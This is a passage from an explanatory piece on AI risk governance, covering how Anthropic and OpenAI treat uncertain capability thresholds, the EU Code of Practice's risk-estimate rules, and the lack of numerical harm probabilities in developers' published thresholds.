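In practice, companies that are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold treat it as if it had. Anthropic has done this for its lower biological threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology while stating that it lacked definitive evidence. This is similar to the rule of blocking a model when there is more than a 9% chance that it exceeds the limit, but neither company has stated what probability would lead it to act.

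European regulators ask for something closer to a risk estimate. The EU's Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, then compare the estimates with criteria they have set in advance. These criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. A developer should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

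The Code lets the developer decide the acceptable level of risk. Setting it in advance prevents last-minute changes, but two companies with identical estimates could reach opposite decisions and both comply. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the level, because the people who bear the risk are mostly outside the company. The Code doesn't require precise probabilities. According to Validaitor, an AI compliance company, developers may express their estimates as probability distributions or as a risk matrix, a grid of categories such as "unlikely" and "severe".

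The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers to methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. That standard should rise as risk models improve. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will judge companies' estimates.

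Touzet and colleagues found in December 2025 that published estimates still consist mostly of capability scores. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues quoted cyber and biological thresholds from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and none of those thresholds includes a numerical probability of harm. It is unclear whether any developer has since published such a probability for one of its own models. Without one, outsiders can check whether a model crossed the company's capability threshold, but not how much risk the company accepted by setting the threshold there.
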